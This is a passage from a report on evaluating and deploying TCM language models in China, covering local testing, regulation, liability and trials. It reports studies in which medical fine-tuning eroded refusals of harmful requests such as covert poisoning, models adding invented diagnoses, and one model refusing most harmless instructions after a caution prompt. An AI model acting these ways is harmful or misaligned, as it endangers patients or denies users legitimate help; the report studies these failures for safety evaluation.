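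Moving a model to another region can change the terminology it encounters as well as the patients. Li and colleagues attribute TCM's lack of a unified naming system partly to regional dialects and local usage. A model trained in one province may not recognise a local herb name in another, and neither may the program that checks for forbidden herb pairs. A clinic can easily detect this problem by running a month of local prescriptions through the software and measuring the share of herb names it cannot match. If that share is well above the 4% that Chen and colleagues found in their records, someone needs to extend the list of names before the clinic uses the model.

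Regional differences in prescribing habits, such as the dose of aconite, are harder to find because the input can look normal. To find them, the hospital has to compare each herb and dose in the model's prescriptions with what its own physicians prescribe.

### Patients instead of clinicians

Patients who type their own symptoms leave out most of what a physician would record, including the tongue and pulse, which are two of the most important findings in TCM. A patient might write only "bloated after meals and always tired". The pulse helps to separate a liver pattern from spleen deficiency, so the prescription can depend on it, but few patients can judge their own pulse in TCM terms. A photograph can show the tongue, although lighting changes its colour.

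Published scores mostly do not cover this situation. Hua and colleagues included a case in LingLan's prescription task only if the notes on all four examinations were complete, and the records in the 60-case study also included tongue and pulse findings. Some newer models accept more than text. Li and colleagues describe ShizhenGPT, which was also trained on images and audio, but taking the pulse would still require a sensor where the patient is.

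A developer could measure the effect by deleting the tongue and pulse findings from 100 complete records and running the model on both versions. If the model's syndrome diagnosis changes in 40 cases, those findings mattered, and a patient-facing model should not name a syndrome without them. If it changes in three, the symptoms may have been enough, or the model may not use the tongue and pulse findings even when it has them. Having physicians diagnose from the same shortened records would show which explanation is more likely.

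Models may also fill gaps with invented details. In the 60-case study, the strong general models usually followed the patient's real problem but added to it. GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation and a history related to blood thinners for a patient with chronic nephritis, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia and a sedating herb to treat it for a patient with a cough. Because these reports were compared with what physicians had written, some additions may have been things the physicians overlooked. A physician can check the record and remove the insomnia, but a patient may mistake it for a diagnosis and take the herb.

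### TCM instead of biomedicine

A model can give a correct TCM answer to a question that urgently needs a biomedical one. In a hypothetical case, a man's right arm suddenly goes weak and his speech becomes slurred. A TCM model identifies "wind-stroke", the traditional category, and prescribes a suitable formula. A TCM examiner might give this answer full marks. But the man is probably having a stroke, and clot-dissolving drugs work only in the first few hours, so the only good advice is to call an ambulance.

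It is unclear how often models make this mistake. The outpatient cases and exam questions in the main comparisons contain few emergencies, and TCM-BEST4SDT gives no credit for a referral. Sha and colleagues point out that common measures often fail to reflect the unequal consequences of errors such as false reassurance or important omissions. For example, a model that handles 99 mild complaints correctly and misses one stroke would score 99% accuracy.

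A better test would use pairs of patients with the same TCM symptoms, where one also has a danger sign, such as black stools or sudden weakness. Researchers would count how often the model refers patients with and without the danger sign, because a model that sends everyone to hospital would catch every emergency but be useless for deciding who needs to go.

Using a biomedical model for TCM produces more visible errors than the reverse. In the 60 cases, HuatuoGPT-II, a general medical model, made mistakes that were obvious to the TCM experts. It is harder to notice the error when a fluent model names a plausible but wrong syndrome, so a hospital should test a model separately in each system of medicine.

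### Another country's drugs and guidelines

Chinese models used abroad will probably apply Chinese guidelines where they do not fit, just as American models misapply American guidelines in China. Chinese guidelines on *H. pylori*, for example, have included furazolidone, an antibiotic not sold in the United States. Mahuang decoction, a common Chinese formula for colds, contains ephedra, which the United States has banned from dietary supplements since 2004.

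There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Qwen 3 Max did only slightly worse on the Chinese radiation oncology exam when it was given in English, so reading English is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but the answer key still followed Chinese practice. A useful test would apply the paired cases of Bergamaschi and colleagues to China and another country. Unavailable drugs are easier to catch because software can check every recommended drug against the local register. This check would miss a drug that is sold in both countries but recommended at different doses.

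### Safety and general ability after fine-tuning

Developers normally train general models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on medicine can make the models less likely to refuse. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 high-risk requests in ten categories, including covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and had GPT-5 judge whether each answer was unsafe.

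| Model | Type | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 4.8% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Medical | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | Medical | 22.6% |

All three medical versions of Llama gave more unsafe answers than the general one, but the increase ranged from 3 to 60 points. The medical Qwen model was hardly worse than its general counterpart, which was already fairly unsafe. Medical training therefore cannot be the whole cause, and how each model was built must matter a great deal. The starting point may be one factor, because Meta also publishes a base version of Llama that has not been trained to refuse requests, and a medical model built on that version would have had few refusals to lose.

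*RefusalGuard* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after ordinary fine-tuning on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The fine-tuning made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, although the training data contained nothing harmful. This is worrying for developers of traditional Chinese medicine models, because many of them also train on exam questions.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, reached a different result. They gave 14 medical models and their general counterparts 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models did better than their counterparts (P = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were safer than the originals in this test, although one of them had done very badly on the poisoning requests. But every Llama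 model tested violated medical ethics on more than 60% of the instructions, so the general versions had few refusals for fine-tuning to remove. The test is therefore weak evidence that medical training is harmless.

None of these studies tested a TCM model. A developer can do this with little effort by giving the same harmful requests to the TCM model and to the model it was tuned from. Some requests should be about toxic herbs, since a model may refuse to discuss cyanide but answer the same question about aconite.

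Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's other skills, as it did when DongYuan became worse at questioning patients. In the smallest Lingdan-V2 model, reinforcement learning on prescriptions raised the average of LingLan's 16 main scores by only 0.3 points, from 63.1 to 63.4. The 6.1-point gain in herb F1 alone would have raised the average by about 0.4 points (6.1/16), so the other 15 scores did not improve on balance and may have fallen slightly. The largest model improved more broadly, by 1.8 points on average, but became slightly worse at extracting information from clinical records. A hospital that uses one model for both prescriptions and record-keeping should retest it on both tasks after any further training.

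To limit such losses, Wei and colleagues used general text, mathematics and computer code for about a sixth of BianCang's pretraining data. The repeated diagnoses show that this is not enough to keep a model reliable on unfamiliar requests.

### Testing the model again on local cases

Local revalidation means testing a model on the patients it will serve before anyone relies on it. The hospital draws a random sample of its own recent cases, removes the diagnosis and prescription, and runs the model with the same prompt and software that its physicians will use. Two local physicians then rate the answers without knowing which came from the model and which from a colleague. None of the cases should come from physicians whose records the developer used for training.

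A fairly small sample is enough to measure common errors. If physicians accept 80% of the model's answers in 200 cases, the true share is probably between about 74% and 86%. At five minutes per answer, two physicians would need about 33 hours in total to rate the model's 200 answers, and another 33 hours to rate the colleagues' answers. This is a noticeable but modest amount of work for a large hospital.

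Rare and dangerous errors need a separate sample. If a model misses none of the n emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 100 emergencies, that is about 3%. A random sample of 200 outpatients may contain no emergencies at all, so the hospital has to collect emergency cases from past records or write them.

A published test can stand in for some of this work if it reports results by specialty. A hospital can then weight them by its own mix of patients:

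expected local score = Σ (local share of specialty k) × (score in specialty k)

The 60-case study is too small for that. It has only four digestive cases, so a digestive department can learn almost nothing from it. The formula also assumes that the model does as well on a given specialty in one place as in another. Lingdan-V2's results give good reason to doubt this.

Nobody seems to have compared hospitals that revalidate models with hospitals that do not, so there is no direct evidence that revalidation protects patients. The argument for it is that results can change substantially between settings, as they did for Lingdan-V2 and BianCang. A day of local testing would have exposed BianCang's repeated diagnoses.

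### Input checks, abstention and referral

Even after a model passes local testing, some patients will be unlike those in the sample, so the system needs a way to detect them. The simplest input checks are fixed rules that require the record to contain the patient's age, current drugs, and tongue and pulse findings, and the complaint to belong to a specialty in which the hospital has tested the model. A more general check turns each case into a vector, as in retrieval, and measures its similarity to the closest training case. If that similarity is lower than it is for 99% of ordinary cases, a physician handles the case.

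Such checks cannot detect when a familiar input has a different correct answer in the new setting, so the system also needs the setting supplied as a separate field.

Input checks also send many ordinary patients to a physician. Liu, Qi and colleagues' layered system requires human review for anyone over 70. In the 60-case study, 14 patients were 70 or older, so this rule alone could send nearly a quarter of a similar group to a physician. Review may well be right for older patients who take several drugs, but a clinic has to plan for the added work.

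Abstention means that the model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. A common method is to ask the same question several times and abstain if the answers differ. This would catch some errors, but not BianCang's, because it gives nearly every patient the same diagnosis and its repeated answers would almost always match. Agreement between repeated answers is useful only if testing has already shown that the model gives different answers to different patients.

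Telling a model to be careful does not reliably make it abstain. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to act responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models, the models' average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small model, MedGemma-4B, began to refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. A test of abstention should therefore report both the share of cases the model answers and its accuracy on those cases. For example, if a model would get 70 of 100 cases right but abstains on 20, including 12 it would have got wrong, it gets 62 of the remaining 80 right. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but eight patients lose a correct answer.

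A refusal alone can leave a patient worse off than a physician's brief "go to hospital now". Li and colleagues separately score how well an answer offers a safe alternative or sends the person to suitable care. They found that external filters, which block a model's dangerous answers, often return a generic refusal when the person needs medical direction. For the man with the weak arm, "I cannot help with this" is nearly as bad as a herbal formula. The system has to tell him to call an ambulance, and it should tell the crew when his symptoms began, because the choice of treatment depends on it.

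## Use in Chinese hospitals and clinics, and the rules that apply

Chinese hospitals adopted language models quickly, but few have published local tests of them. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 deployments of DeepSeek in 48 of them. The earliest dates from 10 February 2025, and within a month there were 37. The hospitals mentioned a prior assessment for 21 of the 58 deployments and gave a result for 13. None described the method or the test cases. The hospitals may have done more testing than they announced, but outsiders cannot check this.

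### What hospitals and clinics use

Most figures on current use come from companies, hospitals and state media, which have an interest in showing progress, and they count installations or users rather than patients who got better. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, put the number of hospitals running their own copy of DeepSeek at more than 830 by June 2025. Afu, a health app from Ant Group, combines AI agents with doctors. According to *스마트폰으로 만나는 AI 홈닥터...中 공중보건에 스며든 디지털 기술* (November 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, this combination is in use in more than 40 cities, and more than five million residents had used it by mid-August. That is about 0.4% of China's population, and the figure doesn't show how many asked a serious medical question.

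Of the 58 DeepSeek deployments in the top 100 hospitals, 60% were meant to help with diagnosis, 50% with writing records, 48% with appointments and 40% with treatment recommendations. At most two were specifically for TCM, though most hospitals named no specialty.

Some hospitals have since built their own systems. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) describes Med-Go, a model whose development was led by doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai. It retrieves a patient's history during the consultation and makes suggestions in complicated cases. The hospital and local government report that 46 community health centres in Shanghai and more than 30 large hospitals elsewhere also have it. West China Hospital in Chengdu reports that its software wrote more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours. The reported saving averages about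 16 minutes per record, which would be plausible for long inpatient documents but not for notes on a four-minute outpatient visit.

Community clinics use models mainly for follow-up and screening. A system at one centre in Beijing monitors patients with chronic diseases and passes high-risk cases to their doctor. In Wuxi, residents answer questions in an app or by voice, and a model selects those at high risk of cancer for further tests. The city's health commission reports that testing found liver and lung cancer clearly more often in this group than in the general population. But any sensible way of selecting high-risk people, including a paper form about age and smoking, would have that result.

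Xinhua describes a TCM "smart clinic" at a hospital in Zhuhai that automatically records the patient's tongue, face and pulse and uses a large model to support the physician's decision. These recordings could supply the findings that a text-only model lacks, but Xinhua gives no results.

### From the first message to the signed prescription

The National Health Commission (国家卫生健康委) and the national TCM administration jointly issued the main rules for online care in *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (2022), so the rules cover herbal prescriptions as well as Western drugs.

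In a hypothetical case, a 52-year-old man who takes an acid suppressant and a herbal formula for chronic gastritis opens a hospital's app, types that his stomach is bloated again, and requests more of both. He answers a language model's questions about how long this has lasted, what else has changed and which other medicines he takes, and the model writes a summary for the physician. The rules do not prohibit this kind of help, but Article 13 requires physicians to verify their own identity before seeing the patient and to provide the care personally. AI software may not impersonate or replace them.

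The physician must then decide whether the consultation can take place online. Article 18 requires the patient to supply records with a clear diagnosis, because online care is only for follow-up visits. If the condition has changed, or the physician judges that this is a first visit, the physician must stop at once and direct the patient to a physical hospital. Suppose the man told the model that food has begun to stick when he swallows. This could be a sign of oesophageal cancer, so he needs an examination rather than a repeat prescription. If the model left the symptom out of its summary, the physician might renew the medicines without knowing about it.

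If the visit can go ahead, the physician decides on the diagnosis, the syndrome and the treatment. Article 21 requires the treating physician to write the prescription personally and strictly forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. The article is less clear on whether a physician may sign a draft written by a model. One could argue that physicians have written the prescription if they read, correct and sign the draft, but not if they click "approve" 200 times a day. A cautious hospital would have the model list possible syndromes and warnings and leave the herbs and doses to the physician. That would rule out the main use of a model like Lingdan-V2, at least online.

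A pharmacist must also check the prescription before an online pharmacy sells the drugs. In May 2026, the national drug regulator issued a guide under which only licensed pharmacists may review these prescriptions, and AI may not do it for them. A lawyer interviewed in 法治日报's *处方药网售新规要求实名购药严禁人工智能替代审方* (2026) warns that it would still break the rules if AI checked a prescription first and a pharmacist then gave it only a token review. The guide also requires diagnosis to come first, then the prescription, then the sale, because some platforms had let customers choose a drug first and produced the prescription afterwards.

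Provinces have added similar bans. Hunan's medical insurance bureau prohibited automatic AI prescriptions in a February 2025 notice on pharmacies, largely repeating the 2022 rule. In July 2026, Hainan's drug regulator banned both automatic AI prescriptions and sham consultations in retail sales of prescription drugs, according to 陵水政府网's *全面禁止AI自动开方、虚假问诊！海南出台处方药零售管理新规* (2026).

These rules leave at least two gaps. First, the 2022 rules apply only to online care, so a physician who uses a model in a consulting room falls under general medical law, although Wang and Zhou advise hospitals to avoid automatic prescriptions there too. Second, customers may never deal with a physician when they buy drugs that need no prescription, which include many Chinese patent medicines. 上观新闻's *AI问诊荐药再到一键下单* (2026) describes apps that take users from an AI consultation to drug advice and a one-click order.

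### The 2030 goal and medical device registration

Regulators restrict what models may do, but the government wants far more clinics to use them. In November 2025, five authorities published a policy with two goals for 2030 (Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector*, 2025). Nearly all primary care institutions, including village clinics, should have AI assistance for diagnosis and treatment, and hospitals of the second grade and above should widely use AI to read scans and support clinical decisions. Xinjiang's plan for 2026–2028 implements this policy and also encourages TCM diagnostic devices and central services that review prescriptions for county hospitals and clinics (新疆卫生健康委's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*).

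The goal and the restrictions are compatible if the model only assists, but someone qualified must judge its output, and village clinics are short of such people. A 2017 official specification, *人工智能辅助诊断技术管理规范*, requires physicians who use AI-assisted diagnosis to have special training and at least five years' experience in the relevant specialty. Many village clinics would probably struggle to meet this requirement. The specification covers only software that clinical trials have shown to be effective, so, read literally, it does not apply to an untested chatbot.

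Software can also count as a medical device, which the developer must register. Wang and Zhou explain that, under the drug regulator's 2021 principles, this depends on whether the software processes data from medical devices, such as scans or heart tracings, for a medical purpose. New types of software that use such data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment are in Class III, the strictest class, while software that only measures or processes the data is in Class II. Software that works only from patients' complaints or written reports is not a device.

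A TCM model that reads tongue photographs or pulse signals therefore probably has to be registered, while one that suggests aconite from a typed description probably does not, even though the second has less information about the patient. Wang and Zhou think that DeepSeek, as hospitals now use it, mostly gives advice and is not a device, but that a product containing it would count as a device if doctors relied mainly on its output.

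Registration also affects local adaptation. According to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, a developer usually needs a further registration for an update that changes an algorithm's performance. Fine-tuning a registered model on one hospital's records could easily count as such an update, but replacing a guideline in the model's document store might not.

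A draft security guide from June 2026 would add duties toward patients. According to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), the draft requires physicians to review and confirm every AI diagnosis or treatment plan, and patients should be told how far AI is involved and may refuse it. Health data law, which restricts where patient records may be sent, also applies to all of these uses.

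### Who is liable

Under China's Civil Code, a hospital is liable for harm to a patient when it or its staff were at fault. The maker of a defective product is liable even without fault, but the patient has to show that the product was defective, which is hard for software that gives different answers to similar questions. Wang and Zhou therefore expect that hospitals and doctors, rather than the developer, would usually be liable for a misdiagnosis involving a hospital's own copy of DeepSeek.

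In the invented case, a court would probably ask whether a reasonable physician would have read the conversation or asked about swallowing. The hospital should have the evidence, because the 2022 rules require hospitals to keep online conversations for at least three years and medical records for 15. If the online clinic is only a second name for a physical hospital, that hospital is responsible.

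A good argument for this arrangement is that the physician is the last person who can stop an error. But the developer knows more about how often the model fails, and may have little reason to reduce errors if others pay the compensation. Wang and Zhou suggest that the developer should pay part of the compensation if flaws in the design or training data contributed to the harm.

No Chinese court appears to have ruled on any of this by late 2025. Wang and Zhou found no malpractice case caused by AI software in the public database of judgments. A widely shared report of a 3-million-yuan lawsuit in Beijing gave a date and a courtroom, but it was false.

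Little is known about enforcement either. Penalties for illegal online drug sales range from fines to the loss of a pharmacy's licence, but published accounts of the new rules don't name any company that has been penalised. In November 2026, 法治日报's *厘清AI诊疗的法治边界* (2026) discussed a video of a doctor who consulted an AI chatbot while seeing a patient with high blood pressure. The person filming accused the doctor of relying on AI for the prescription. According to the article, many hospitals have no policy that distinguishes medical systems from public chatbots or states when staff may not use public chatbots. Legal commentators cited in the article want the law to specify how carefully a doctor must check a model's output.

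### Trials in outpatient care

The best prospective evidence from China is on history-taking, which is easier and safer than prescribing. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model, at two large hospitals in western China. PreA questioned patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to go straight to the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 participants and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines.

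| Average minutes per patient | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient talks to PreA | 3.51 | 0 |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| Specialist's total time | 3.39 | 4.48 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA, or about 24% shorter when the time specialists spent reading is included. Help from staff made no significant difference. Specialists in the trial saw 15.3% more patients per shift than matched colleagues outside it, but that comparison was not randomised, and faster physicians may have been more willing to take part.

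Patients who used PreA rated communication with the specialist at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 in the group without it. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings. Specialists rated the PreA reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports. The control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any written history would have scored higher.

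The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can save specialists time in crowded hospitals. It did not measure whether patients recovered sooner or whether specialists missed fewer diseases, and a shorter consultation could be worse for a patient with a complicated problem.

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial by many of the same researchers, with 2,113 residents of 11 provinces. All participants used a chatbot, and half first watched short videos on how to talk to one. The video group scored 2.95 on a five-point scale of how well people understood their own health needs, and the others scored 2.34. This shows that the videos helped, but not that the chatbot did, because no group received ordinary care. The researchers had wanted such a group, but there were too few primary care doctors, and those they approached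 were reluctant to have their work recorded.

Neither trial tested a model that prescribes herbs. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports that general models outscored physicians on written cases, and it calls for prospective clinical evaluation.

### A model that learned from real consultations

Before the PreA trial, Tao and colleagues tested local adaptation by fine-tuning a copy of PreA on 515 consultations they had recorded in rural clinics and urban community centres. Experts then rated the original and the fine-tuned copy on 300 simulated consultations.

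| Score out of 5 | PreA | PreA tuned on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The tuned version gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest needed tests in 39%. It also copied the doctors' brusque tone. The recorded consultations lasted roughly two to four minutes, and the model learned the shortcuts doctors take when they have so little time.

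The comparison somewhat favours the original PreA, because the researchers had refined it on 300 virtual patients from the same collection as the test cases, and 515 conversations is a small training set. A doctor who already knows a patient may also have good reason to skip questions that a guideline recommends. Even so, these factors don't easily explain a drop of more than two points in diagnosis. Developers who want a model to fit Chinese clinics should decide which local habits it should learn before training it on recordings that include all of them.

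### Whether physicians catch a model's errors

Nearly all the rules depend on a physician noticing when the model is wrong. For the PreA trial, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the notes of specialists who had read PreA's reports from the notes of those who had not. It did no better than chance, which offers some reassurance. They call this compelling evidence that specialists did not simply adopt the model's conclusions.

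The evidence on whether specialists copied PreA is weaker than that. If PreA usually suggested what the specialist would have written anyway, the notes would look much the same with or without copying. The notes were also often incomplete. They agreed with PreA's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, disagreed in at most 5.7%, and contained no diagnosis in the rest. When specialists did write a diagnosis, it matched PreA's at least 92% of the time. That could mean that PreA was usually right or that specialists usually went along with it.

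Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, enough to read perhaps 100 Chinese characters. They could take in a summary but not check it against the conversation, so they would catch an absurd diagnosis more easily than a missing symptom. Even with more time, the TCM physicians whom Liu and colleagues tested did not improve on DeepSeek-R1's plans.

Small failure rates matter at the scale of a large hospital. If 2% of 1.1 million AI-written records contained a serious error and physicians caught 80% of these, 4,400 records with serious errors would remain in the files. The next physician to read one would treat the error as fact, and future models might be trained on it.

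A hospital could measure how often its physicians catch errors by planting some in practice cases. Counting how often physicians edit real drafts is easier but ambiguous, because a physician who changes nothing may have a good draft or may not have read it.

### Too fast for hospitals, too slow for villages

In 2025, a group of Chinese researchers warned in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon", as The Wire China reported. They were concerned about privacy and plausible but false answers. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) calls the researchers a rare voice of caution when at least 300 hospitals had already begun using the model.

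Supporters say the models improve efficiency and can help places with too few doctors. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) reports a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-ups. In Xinhua's *AI finds expanding uses in traditional medicine, hurdles remain* (2026), the TCM expert Huang Luqi argues that models can give grassroots doctors reliable guidance and make TCM care more consistent. Li, Li and colleagues put China's supply of general practitioners at 2.77 per 10,000 people, compared with 12.8 in Western Europe. Even a mediocre model may be an improvement for patients who would otherwise have no doctor.

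But this supports a different rollout from the one in early 2025. Of the roughly 830 hospitals Wang and Zhou count, 445 were tertiary hospitals, which already have the most specialists. Rural residents also gained less from the training videos than urban residents (0.53 points compared with 0.73). In an early pilot in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four of ten people finished a consultation until the team adapted the software to poor connections.

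The reply is more convincing for simpler work. A model that takes histories, drafts records and gives reminders about danger signs could help a village doctor a good deal at little risk. The warning is more convincing for diagnosis and prescribing, because a village doctor is less likely than a specialist to notice a wrong syndrome diagnosis or an unsafe dose. Prescribing support should therefore come later in village clinics, after local revalidation and with a pharmacist or a county hospital checking the prescriptions.

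The 2030 goal also offers a chance to find out who is right. The government cannot equip hundreds of thousands of clinics at once, so some will have to wait. If it chose the order by lottery, researchers could compare emergency admissions, missed cancers and herb poisonings between clinics that had the model and clinics still waiting for it.
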